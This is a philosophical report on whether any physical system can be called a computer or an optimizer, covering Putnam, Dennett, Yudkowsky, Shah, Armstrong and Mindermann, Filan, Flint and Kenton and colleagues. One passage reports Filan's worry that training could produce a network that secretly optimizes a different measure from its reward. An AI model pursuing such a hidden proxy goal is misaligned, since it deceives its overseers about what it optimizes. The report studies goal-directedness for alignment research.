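2. Something therefore has to divide the continuous process into those states. Lerchner calls this alphabetizing, and he calls whoever does it a mapmaker.
3. Only an active agent that has experiences can be a mapmaker.
4. Computation therefore presupposes experience and can't be what produces it.

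Lerchner distinguishes his position from the view that consciousness requires biology. He considers that view an empirical claim that doesn't identify the logical mistake he sees in computational theories of consciousness. He thinks these theories mistake a description that depends on a mapmaker for an intrinsic physical process. Searle had said that symbols need an interpreter, and Lerchner adds that the interpreter must already be conscious.

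Most of the disagreement will probably be about step 3. Gate P responds differently to inputs above and below 5 volts whether or not anyone is watching, and if the next device in the circuit switches on only above 5 volts, that device has divided the voltages into two groups. Lerchner could answer that the device is just responding to continuous voltages, and that only a mapmaker can turn its response into a meaningful state. But Chalmers's definition requires only that states affect one another in the right pattern, so he could agree that meaning needs a mind and still deny that implementation does. To refute him, Lerchner needs to show that the pattern itself depends on a mapmaker. Shagrir's gates may give Lerchner some support, because they contain two such patterns and nothing in the circuit favours either.

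*Computation enables action*, a response on the forum LessWrong, praises some of Lerchner's new concepts but calls it absurd to think machine consciousness is impossible, since there is nothing magical about biological brains. This doesn't quite answer Lerchner's argument, which doesn't rely on anything special about biology. Schweizer's position is more awkward for Lerchner. Schweizer agrees that discrete states are idealizations we impose on continuous processes, and notes that Turing said the same in 1950, but he concludes only that computation is a tool for describing physical systems. If engineers built a machine with the full range of human cognitive capacities, Schweizer would be willing to call it a success, though he leaves open whether it would have conscious experience.

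## The claim that every system optimizes, 1981 to 2020

Schweizer compares his view of computation to Dennett's view of beliefs, which had already faced a triviality objection close to the claim that every system optimizes for whatever it ends up doing.

### Dennett's lectern

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out a method of prediction that he called the intentional strategy, or taking the intentional stance. It has four steps:

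1. Treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The strategy works on people almost all the time, and Dennett also applies it to clams, chess computers and thermostats. He holds that if the strategy makes many reliable predictions about something's behaviour, that thing really has beliefs.

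He then tries the strategy on the lectern in his lecture room. He supposes that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett asks whether this makes the lectern an intentional system and answers, "If it is, anything at all is."

Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew that it would do nothing and "tailored the beliefs and desires to fit in a quite unprincipled way". His objection would apply even if someone had made the same correct prediction the day before. It goes further than Copeland's ban on labels chosen after the fact, since it also excludes goals named in advance if they add nothing to what we could already predict.

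An observer who is free to adjust both the beliefs and the desires they attribute to an object is very hard to refute. If a caretaker carries the lectern into the corridor, an agent that wanted to be at the centre of the civilized world would try to get back. The lectern doesn't, but the observer can say that it now believes the corridor is the centre.

One worry about Dennett's answer is that predictive gain depends on who is predicting. A physicist with unlimited powers of calculation could predict a person's behavior from the movements of particles and would gain nothing by mentioning beliefs. Dennett imagines Martians who can do this, and who foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He argues that they miss a real pattern unless they notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same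 effect on the market. In his view, we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

This reply works better for the lectern than for Nagel's marble, which also reaches the same result by many routes. Dennett could say that simple mechanics already predicts where the marble will end up, but then the marble differs from the stockbroker only in degree.

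### Optimization in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to calculate how small a target a system has hit. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline probability for each of them. If the system ends in outcome x, then:

optimization in bits = −log₂(total baseline probability of all outcomes ranked at least as high as x)

When the outcomes are equally likely, this probability is just the share of outcomes that would have been at least as good. Each halving of the share adds one bit. Suppose a system has eight equally likely end states and ends in state 5. Its score depends on the ranking:

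| Ranking | End states ranked at least as high as 5 | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is the target and the others tie below it | 5 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Higher numbers are better | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| Lower numbers are better | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 bits |
| 5 comes last | all eight | 8/8 | 0 bits |

The system did the same thing in every row. An observer who picks the ranking afterwards can always award the maximum.

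The score means much more if we fix the ranking in advance. Suppose the ranking has no ties and the system ends in one of the eight states at random. It then has a 1 in 8 chance of scoring 3 bits, and it scores about 1.1 bits on average. The chance that a random outcome scores at least b bits is at most 2⁻ᵇ, so a random outcome would score 20 bits or more at most about once in a million attempts. This bound fails if the observer fits the ranking to the outcome, because a random outcome then gets the top score every time. Yudkowsky regards highly optimized events as strong evidence for processes that optimize. That is right only if we have independent grounds for the ranking.

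Yudkowsky was aware of the problem. He imagines 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking sequence, and asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. If one did, the score is 30 bits, since the sequence had a probability of about one in a billion.

He answers that a claim about what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should shorten our total description of events. The coin sequence takes 30 bits to write down. If we say that a mind wanted it, we still need 30 bits to specify what the mind wanted, and a few more to say that there was a mind. Now suppose the system with eight end states runs ten times and ends in state 5 each time. Listing the results also takes 30 bits, but naming state 5 once takes only 3, plus a fixed number of bits to say that the system always ends there.

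That saving isn't enough by itself. Yudkowsky points out that "the coin always comes up heads" is as good a description as "the coin always wants to come up heads". He therefore also requires that no better description leave out optimization. He expects a description that mentions optimization to be the better one when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Flint's later definition makes a similar resistance to disturbance part of optimization itself, whereas Yudkowsky treats it as a reason for an observer to describe a system as optimizing.

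Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), had likewise suggested that we talk of purpose when it seems simpler than describing a mechanism. He also proposed that a system made for a purpose should not do much that is irrelevant to it. He compares two cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. Both rule 254 and rule 30 produce a uniformly expanding pattern, but rule 30 also does a lot else, so it is more plausible that someone designed rule 254 to produce that pattern. Wolfram concedes that ordinary engineering rarely comes close to minimal designs, and that nobody can be certain what a system was made for just by looking at it.

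A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a different problem, which remains even if the ranking is fair. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a score that high less than one time in a thousand. We therefore need to compare how probable the outcome would be with an optimizer and without one.

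The baseline is also a choice. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, this default distribution can represent what we expect if we don't act, or if we take some default action. If state 5 had a default probability of one half, the target {5} would score only 1 bit. If the baseline takes account of everything about a deterministic system, including its starting state, then state 5 has a probability of 1 and every ranking scores 0. A useful baseline has to leave out the process whose optimization we want to measure, so we need to know which part of the system that process is.

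### A utility function for any behaviour

Coherence arguments aim to show that a sensible agent must act as if it ranked outcomes by a utility function. Suppose a diner will pay a penny to swap onion pizza for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for mushroom, and another to swap mushroom for onion. After three swaps he has the pizza he started with and three pennies fewer. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* explains that a diner with any consistent ordering of the toppings won't pay to go in circles. Three toppings can be consistently ordered in at least six ways, and consistency alone doesn't favour any of them.

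Some people concluded that a very intelligent AI system, which we should not expect to catch in mistakes like the diner's, would maximize expected utility and would therefore be dangerously goal-directed. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objected that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. His construction starts from the agent's whole policy, which gives an action a for every possible history h of what has happened so far. He defines

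U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that does nothing but twitch is following an optimal policy if it earns 1 for each step on which it follows that policy. Over ten steps it earns 10, and any policy that departs from it at least once earns at most 9. Shah says others had given this construction before him.

Shah's result is stronger than a target chosen after a single run, because the utility function covers histories that never occur as well as the one that does. We therefore can't dismiss it by asking what the robot would have done in other circumstances. The light switch's paper strip met every strong conditional for a similar reason. Both the strip and a utility function over histories can treat any two situations with different pasts as different.

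When the diner gets his onion pizza back, his history includes three swaps and three lost pennies. A function over histories can rank "onion after three swaps" above "onion at the start", which makes his behaviour consistent. A function over pizzas alone would have to rank onion above itself. Shah points out that in a world without chance, most of the standard axioms for expected utility don't apply, leaving the requirement that preferences be transitive. An observer can satisfy that requirement by ranking whichever history the agent chose above the one it rejected.

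Replies to Shah mostly accept the construction. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls the argument "technically sound" but tries to connect coherence to goals through how well a utility function describes and predicts behaviour. The function that fits the twitching robot is longer than a plain description of the twitching and can't be used to predict what the robot will do. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah's conclusion, though her title claims only a force toward goals, not a guarantee of them. Neither reply refutes Shah's logical point, so inferring goals from coherence still requires a further premise, such as that the agent cares about the final state of the world rather than the exact path to it.

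### A quantity that always rises

Histories never repeat, because each is longer than the one before. Putnam's argument also required that physical states never repeat, and that premise gives a similar result about optimization. This report derives that result below; it is not taken from any of these writers.

Let x(t) be the total physical state of a system at time t, and suppose, as the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior requires, that the system is never in the same total state twice. Define a function on the states it passes through by

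u(x(t)) = t.

We need to check two things:

- **Each state gets exactly one number.** This could fail only if the system were in the same state at two different times, and the premise excludes that.
- **The number always rises.** If t₂ is later than t₁, then u(x(t₂)) = t₂, which is greater than t₁ = u(x(t₁)).

Every system that satisfies Putnam's premise therefore has some measure that always increases. For the rock, u goes from 0 at 12:00 to 7 at 12:07. If we call the rock's total state at 12:07 the target, the rock gets steadily closer to it by this measure, even if its temperature never changes.

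The converse also holds. If a system returns to an earlier state, u would have to give that state a higher value than it already has. In the simplest case, an oscillator alternates between two total states, 0 and 1. The step from 0 to 1 requires u(1) > u(0), and the step back requires u(0) > u(1). No function satisfies both, so an always-rising function exists exactly when no total state recurs. The most similar published procedure is probably the one in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, which uses an agent's choices to put final states in order and takes each state's position as its value. It also works only if the choices contain no cycles.

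This is exactly parallel to Putnam's argument, because u is one of his state maps. It assigns the formal state t to the physical state at time t, and the automaton it implements is a counter that goes up and never returns to zero. We add only the convention that higher numbers are better. A real light switch can therefore have such a function if we describe every particle in it, since it never returns to exactly the same state. If we coarse-grain it to "open" and "closed", it becomes the two-state oscillator, which has no such function.

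Requiring strong conditionals doesn't rule out this function, just as it didn't rule out Chalmers's clock. If a system contains a reliable clock with infinitely many states, we can let u be the clock's reading. Then u rises from every starting state, whatever happens to the rest of the system. In a deterministic machine with finitely many total states, no function of the state can rise forever, because the machine must eventually repeat a state or stop.

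Restricting u to smooth functions would also help, at least over long periods. *Defining optimization* observes that the laws governing physical systems are often ergodic, meaning roughly that a trajectory eventually spreads out over the state space. Such a trajectory passes extremely close to states it visited long before, so u must assign very different numbers to nearly identical states. Godfrey-Smith's similarity requirement excludes this kind of arbitrary grouping from computation. Over the rock's seven minutes, however, u may be perfectly smooth.

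### Fixed outcomes and free labels

*Defining optimization*, a statement by the research group Dovetail, doesn't treat the trivial target as a serious challenge and makes no comparison with Putnam. The comparison here is again an inference from the arguments.

Putnam starts with a given automaton and chooses a state map that fits it. A critic who says the rock was optimizing for 31.4 degrees starts instead with a physical description of the outcome and chooses a target to match. The critic's argument shows only that every system optimizes for something.

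If we can also choose how to label the outcomes, we get the stronger conclusion that every system optimizes as strongly as possible for everything. In the example with eight end states, the system ended in state 5 and scored 0 bits under a ranking that put state 5 last. Suppose the same ranking put state 1 first. If we swap the labels of states 1 and 5, the system has ended in "state 1" and scores 3 bits. The same swap works for every ranking with a single top outcome.

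Few people would accept that swap, although Putnam does much the same thing when he assigns A and B to the states of a rock. The difference is that an automaton's state A is defined only by its place in the rule, that is, by which states lead to it and which state follows it. If the physical transitions fit the rule, no further fact about A can show that the assignment was wrong. "Twenty degrees" has a meaning apart from any rule for this system. A room at 31 degrees affects thermometers, butter and people differently from a room at 20 degrees, so it is false to say that the room is at 20. We can consistently relabel the whole scale, as when we change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but that relabels the target too, and the rock still misses it.

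Targets described in abstract terms are more vulnerable to relabelling. The rules of chess specify which positions count as checkmate, but not what a king must be made of. An observer could use Putnam's method to match the rock's successive states to the moves of a recorded game that White wins, then claim that the rock steered toward that win. Chalmers's objections apply unchanged: the rock would have gone through the same states if Black had played differently, and no part of it corresponds to a particular piece. Constraints on implementation can therefore protect definitions of optimization against relabelled outcomes. They don't exclude a target chosen after the fact and described in physical terms, because that argument doesn't rely on a suspect mapping of states.

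Dennett's thermostat shows how both kinds of description can apply to one device. We may say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But the same control mechanism, connected to a water tank or a train, would regulate the water level or the speed. Nothing inside the mechanism makes its states about heat, so Dennett replaces the belief that the room is too cold with the schema that some A is too F. As we give the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel, it becomes less suited to controlling anything except room temperature, and fewer interpretations of its states remain satisfactory. Dennett thinks that one interpretation may eventually be the only practical one, though never the only one possible in principle.

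Dovetail's confidence therefore seems justified for outcomes like the temperature of a room, provided that a definition doesn't count a state as a target just because the system reached it. It is less justified for goals stated in terms of beliefs, wins or rewards, because someone still has to say which physical states count as those.

### A free decision procedure

An observer who has fixed both the outcomes and the goal can still assume that the agent pursues the goal well or badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this choice because some researchers want machines to learn what people value by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so a machine has to infer their values and how they make decisions together.

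Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by three things:

- A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state.
- A planner p turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases.
- A policy π gives the action that the person takes in each state.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the person's behaviour, described by a policy π, if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The planner that ignores its input and always produces π meets this condition, so any reward function fits any behaviour.

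We can now set out what each argument fixes and what it leaves free. The behaviour of the system is given in every case.

| Argument | Also given | Chosen to fit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's rock | the automaton | the state map | Every system implements every automaton without inputs |
| Post-hoc target | a physical description of outcomes | the target | Every system optimizes for something |
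| Relabelled outcomes | the target, in abstract terms | what each outcome counts as | Every system optimizes for everything |
| Shah's construction | the form of histories and actions | the utility function | Every agent maximizes something |
| Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem | the reward function | the planner | Every agent pursues every reward, well or badly |

Their theorem has the same "every description" form as Putnam's, but it needs no strange labels for actions or outcomes. It also assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in states that never arise, so neither more observation nor requiring strong conditionals can help.

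This could have serious consequences for a machine that has to serve the person. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. The machine can't rule out that reward function, because observing the person doesn't rule out any.

The natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. They argue that this makes matters no better. Consider a driver who stops at red lights and usually gets home safely. A sensible account is that she wants to arrive safely and plans fairly well, with some lapses. But three degenerate accounts also fit everything she does:

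- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- She is perfectly rational, and at each moment she wants only to do exactly what she does. The reward is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, which is Shah's construction with states in place of histories.
- She hates whatever she does and always chooses the action with the lowest reward.

These degenerate accounts are all about as short as possible. Any compatible pair lets us compute the policy by applying p to R, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. A short program can also build each degenerate account from the policy, so none of them is much longer than the policy. The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what a person will pay, and why the effect is greater for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and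 Mindermann argue for this last claim but leave it as a conjecture.

They do prove that any account of an agent's behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well and is about as simple. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. If the sensible account of the driver fits her behaviour, so does one in which she wants to crash and systematically chooses what is worst for that aim. The two accounts differ in length only by the few instructions needed to insert two minus signs.

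All these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible account takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable language as one in which their basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take only short programs. This assumption is mild, but it means that simplicity depends partly on the observer's choices.

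Preferring simpler interpretations is a better reply to Putnam's triviality argument about computation than to the similar argument about optimization. The trivial mappings from physical to computational states that Millhouse compared take longer to describe than the sensible ones, but when behavior is explained by a planner and a reward function, the trivial explanations are among the shortest.

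People still routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because behaviour alone can't establish them, and they compare the problem to Hume's point that we can't derive an ought from an is.

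Dennett's test of predictive gain can replace some of these assumptions when an observer doesn't yet know the whole policy. Someone who has watched the driver on ten roads can predict what she will do on an eleventh from the hypothesis that she wants to arrive safely. The hypothesis that she wants to perform exactly the actions already recorded makes no prediction there. But the hypothesis that she wants to crash and always chooses badly also passes the test, because it makes the same predictions as the first hypothesis on every road.

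## Counterfactual and causal tests for optimization, 2018 to 2026

Chalmers objected that Putnam's rock would not have followed the automaton's rule if a cloud had covered the sun. The same objection applies to the claim that the rock was optimizing for 31.4 degrees at 12:07, because under a cloud it would have been cooler and nothing in the rock would have compensated. Requiring a system to reach its target in other circumstances too therefore seems like a good way to exclude targets chosen after the fact. But strong conditionals did not exclude every false implementation of an automaton, since Chalmers's clock and dial satisfied them, and clocks also cause problems for definitions of optimization.

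### The bottle cap and the liver

Under the simplest counterfactual test, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan counts Yudkowsky's measure as a definition of this type and gives two counterexamples to such definitions.

Filan's first example, which he credits to Abram Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill, so the bottle keeps far more water with the cap on. Yet the cap is only a rigid object that somebody made for that purpose. Filan admits that this example is not very compelling, because Yudkowsky also required that there be no simpler description that leaves out optimization, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler.

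That answer doesn't work for Filan's liver, which is hard to describe. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and his bank balance would fall. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine the liver doing anything that would make him much richer. The liver therefore passes the test almost perfectly, but it is not optimizing his bank balance.

A commenter suggested that the bottle cap and the liver are at least downstream from an optimizer, since people designed the cap and evolution shaped the liver. Filan replied that this still gives the wrong targets, because it would put his liver downstream from an optimizer of his income. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing equipment, which would stay on the bottle even if people tried hard to remove it. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances. Asking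 what a system does when obstructed seems a better use of counterfactuals than imagining the system gone, because we learn more about the system that way.

Filan wanted a definition that refers to a system's internal workings. He worried that someone might train a neural network to earn a reward and unknowingly get one that itself optimizes for a different measure, which had only coincided with the reward so far. For this purpose, a definition should let people recognize such a network from its algorithm before they run it. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

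### Flint's answer

Under Flint's definition, an optimizing system moves into a small target set from anywhere in a larger basin, despite disturbances. This excludes the bottle cap because its basin and target are the same set, the arrangements in which the water is inside the bottle, and because a water molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in.

*The ground of optimization* treats the liver differently. Flint counts a person earning money, together with the economy, as an optimizing system, but he thinks that in general we can't single out the part of such a system that does the optimizing. He compares trying to do so to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the liver clearly regulates things in the body, and that the puzzle was only why income isn't one of them. On Flint's view that question doesn't arise, but his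 view doesn't explain why "the liver optimizes for income" sounds so much worse than "the robot optimizes for getting the ball to the bottom".

Flint uses his robot example to show that optimization comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom wherever we put it, but a fence across the slope will stop it. If we add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the fence. The system is now a more robust optimizing system because it withstands more kinds of disturbance. It is also easier to redirect, since changing a few memory cells could make the robot carry the ball to the top instead, whereas no microscopic change would make the ball alone roll somewhere else.

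A reviewer of the essay noted that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that reaches the target from every state in the basin must also reach it after a disturbance that leaves the system in the basin. The redundancy shows how close Flint's definition is to Chalmers's strong conditional, although Flint requires the right eventual outcome rather than the right next state.

### A leaf, a rock and billiard balls

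In the comments, a reader argued that this definition covers nearly everything. A leaf turns into dirt from almost any starting condition. A hot rock cools to the temperature of the air. Moving one billiard ball changes the final arrangement, as Flint had said, but the balls all stop either way, so "every ball at rest" can be the target.

Flint answered that the leaf and the rock are cases of increasing disorder. Most arrangements of a leaf's atoms are disordered, so the target includes nearly every possible arrangement, not a small set of them. Similarly, in most arrangements of the molecules in the rock and the air, the two have about the same temperature. But he agreed that the billiard balls meet his definition, and compared them to a ball rolling down a hill, which also meets it. He said the definition was meant to avoid the assumption that optimization requires an agent.

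These answers don't fit together well. Another commenter observed that the rolling ball and the billiard balls also become more disordered if we consider the full system. A 10-gram marble that drops 1 centimetre releases about a thousandth of a joule as heat. At room temperature, this multiplies the number of molecular arrangements open to the marble, the bowl and the air by a factor of about 10 to the power of 10¹⁷. The marble's target is then almost the entire basin if we count molecular arrangements, just as it is for the rock. We could make the target tiny by counting only the marble's positions, but then we should also be allowed to count only the rock's temperatures, and the rock qualifies too.

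Flint can count either way, but he needs to count the same way for both. The first section's conclusion that a rock in steady sunlight is an optimizer depends on counting the rock's own temperatures. For the reader's other examples, such as a knife that gets duller with use, we also have to decide what to count.

### What recovery excludes

Flint's definition excludes some systems no matter which target an observer picks. The proof below and the results about clocks and cells that follow it are derived in this report; neither Flint nor the commenters give them.

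Take a system with finitely many states that is reversible, meaning that no two states have the same successor. Let T be a target that the system never leaves once it is inside. Then no state outside T ever leads into T:

1. Suppose T contains k states. Each of them has its successor in T, because the system never leaves.
2. These k successors are all different, because the system is reversible. They therefore include every state in T.
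3. If a state outside T led into T, its successor would also be the successor of some state inside T. Reversibility forbids this.

The basin of such a target is never larger than the target itself, and a system knocked out of the target never returns. Shalizi's objection to Ashby, that frictionless systems do not shrink many starting states into a few final ones, has the same source. The result applies to every possible target T, so choosing the target after the fact doesn't avoid it. This differs from Putnam's argument, in which a suitable map was always available.

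### What recovery admits

A clock can pass Flint's test if it has infinitely many states. Let its readings be 0, 1, 2 and so on, with each step adding one, and let the target be any reading greater than n. From a reading k outside the target, the clock reaches the target in n + 1 − k steps and then stays there. If someone sets it back, whether before or after it reaches the target, it still ends up there.

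This clock doesn't contradict the proof, even though no two of its readings have the same successor, because step 2 fails for an infinite target. The successors of n + 1, n + 2, n + 3 and so on are n + 2, n + 3, n + 4 and so on, which leaves n + 1 free to be the successor of n.

A defender of Flint's definition could object that the target isn't small, because it contains all but n + 1 of the readings. This objection doesn't apply to a wind-up kitchen timer, which can start at any whole number of minutes from 0 to 60, runs down to 0 and stops. Its target is one reading out of 61, and turning the dial back up only delays its return to 0. Because every reading leads to 0, the timer isn't reversible, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

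If most physical systems contain a reliable clock, as Chalmers thought, then most systems optimize for "later than step n", and requiring a system to recover from disturbances doesn't exclude this trivial target. But the clock doesn't optimize for "earlier than step n" or for anything unrelated to its reading, so the argument shows only that most systems optimize for something, not that they optimize for everything.

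### Choosing the cells

Even the objection about size fails if an observer may group states freely. The observer can put every reading later than n into a single cell and each of the other n + 1 readings in its own cell. The target is then one cell out of n + 2, however many readings it contains. A commenter on Flint's essay described a similar trick of adding any number of dummy variables to a system's description and stipulating that they all go to zero after one step. The basin then becomes as large as we like while the target stays the same size.

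Grouping states freely can also make a reversible system appear to converge. Suppose the states are the numbers 0 to 7, and each state x goes to x + 4, starting again from 0 after 7. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 are four separate cells and 4, 5, 6 and 7 together form a fifth, then all four separate cells lead to the fifth.

| Cell now | Detailed state now | Detailed state next | Cell next |
|---|---|---|---|
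| A | 0 | 4 | E |
| B | 1 | 5 | E |
| C | 2 | 6 | E |
| D | 3 | 7 | E |
| E | 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | A, B, C or D |

Four cells lead into one, so an observer who records only the cells sees four different conditions become the same one. The detailed states remain distinct, but the observer no longer records the differences between them.

If the system must stay in the target, this trick fails, because the system leaves E at the next step. The proof about reversible systems covers every set of detailed states, including E, so the trick had to fail. A condition from the theory of implementation would also exclude it. A state map for an FSA without inputs must take each formal state to a single next state, but E can lead to A, B, C or D. More generally, no two cells can merge if we group the states of a finite reversible system so that each cell always leads to the same next cell. Every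 detailed state has a predecessor, so every cell has one too. Since each cell has only one successor and the number of cells is finite, no cell can have two predecessors.

This transfer from computation to optimization excludes too much. If we idealize a marble, its bowl and the surrounding air as a sealed, finite and reversible system, the marble doesn't stay at the bottom forever either, because after an extremely long time the molecules would happen to push it back up the side. *The ground of optimization* suggests one remedy for the related problem of power sources running out, which is to require only that the system tend toward its target up to some time limit.

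With a time limit, the marble counts as an optimizer again, but so do systems whose states we group arbitrarily. Suppose a system steps through 1,000 states in a ring, and we give the first ten states a cell each and put the other 990 in one cell. The system reaches the large cell within ten steps from any start, returns to it if we move the system back, and stays there for 990 steps at a time. We therefore also need a rule about which groupings are legitimate and how to measure their size. Something like Godfrey-Smith's similarity requirement for computation seems necessary, with the same problem of deciding how similar the grouped states must be.

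### If actions had different effects

The reviewer who found Flint's clause redundant also had a more fundamental objection, that agency requires learning as well as optimization. An agent can steer a whole class of environments toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball rolling into a valley doesn't learn anything.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a test that draws a similar distinction. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Their test therefore changes how the world responds to the system's actions, whereas Flint's changes the system's state without changing how the world works.

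One of their examples is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimally shaped for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They work through the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves as it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. Suppose we now do the following:

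1. Move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left.
2. Put the cheese back and make the ice worse, so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. It should again learn to choose left, because that now tends to carry it to the right.
3. Make the chance of getting cheese the same in every square. The mouse should no longer respond to changes in the ice.

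The third change shows that the mouse responded to the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. They represent each relationship, such as how a choice affects position, with a mechanism variable that an experimenter can change. An algorithm then uses the results to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals.

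This test rules out several of the trivial cases. Shah's twitching robot maximizes a utility function that rewards each twitch, but it would go on twitching if the function penalized twitches instead. The liver would go on breaking down toxins even if a healthy liver made people poorer, so income isn't its goal. In both cases the test tells us something we couldn't learn from the system's existing policy, even if we knew what that policy prescribes for every possible history. An observer can still name any outcome as the target, but naming it doesn't make the system adapt to changes that affect that outcome.

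Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses the best available policy after any change the experimenter makes. Another is that only decisions respond to changes in the way that identifies an agent. The theorem is therefore mainly a proof that we can find the agents if the world divides cleanly into agents and other things, rather than a proof that everything passing the test is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that without the stronger assumptions, the algorithm may report decisions where there are none.

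### The clock, the thermostat and the marble

The clock fails this test. If we changed its gears so that each tick moved the hand backwards, the clock would run backwards, whereas a system that adapted its behaviour to reach "later than step n" would find a way to reverse its ticking. The clock satisfied Flint's conditional because resetting the hand doesn't change the gears.

The thermostat also fails, which may be more surprising because it satisfied Sommerhoff's definition. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. It compensates for changes in the weather but not for a change in what its switch does.

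They point out, however, that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The training process is an agent, but a finished policy that no longer learns usually isn't. They consider this an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

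That seems right about thermostats, but it makes the answer depend heavily on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system includes the manufacturer, Filan's bottle cap is part of an agent whose goal is to keep water in bottles. An identical thermostat that formed by accident would have no goal on either reading, because no process behind it would have adapted. The functional accounts of computation similarly implied that an accidental copy of a brain would not compute. On this test, though, the copy would have a goal, since it could still learn. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) ignores a machine's origins and relies instead on an interpretation map for its internal states.

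Nagel's marble is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose its goal is a particular spot on the table, directly under the middle of the bowl. If we tilt the bowl so that rolling downhill leads away from that spot, the marble still rolls downhill, so it fails the test. But suppose its goal is to be as low as possible, and its action is to roll left or right. The shape of the bowl determines how this action affects its height. If we reshape the bowl so that it slopes down only to the left, the marble rolls left. If we flatten the bowl so that rolling doesn't change the marble's height, it stays where it is. The marble then responds to changes much as the mouse did.

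The marble responds only to the slope directly under it. Suppose there is a shallow dip to its right and, to its left, a low ridge with a deep pit beyond. The marble rolls into the dip, however deep the pit is. At most, then, it adapts to the effect of its next tiny movement. A defender of the test could point to this limit, but it doesn't show that the marble fails the test. To exclude the marble, the defender would have to say that the slope pushes it and is not an effect of its action, which brings back Nagel's difficulty of deciding what to take as given.

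| System | Flint's definition | *Discovering Agents*, system alone | *Discovering Agents*, with the process that created it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | yes |
| Kitchen timer | yes | no | yes |
| Thermostat in a room | yes | no | yes |
| Marble in a natural hollow | yes | depends on the description | depends on the description |
| Mouse that learns | yes | yes | yes |

In the last two columns, only the verdicts on the thermostat and on the mouse on its own come from Kenton and colleagues. The rest result from applying their test to cases from earlier in the debate.

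### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticizes *Discovering Agents* for never defining what makes a variable a mechanism. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers. The 2024 paper diagrams a mouse's situation in two ways, once with mechanism variables and once with the same causal facts expressed by ordinary variables. The *Discovering Agents* algorithm finds an agent only in the first diagram. The 2024 paper also favors a measure of degree over a yes-or-no answer.

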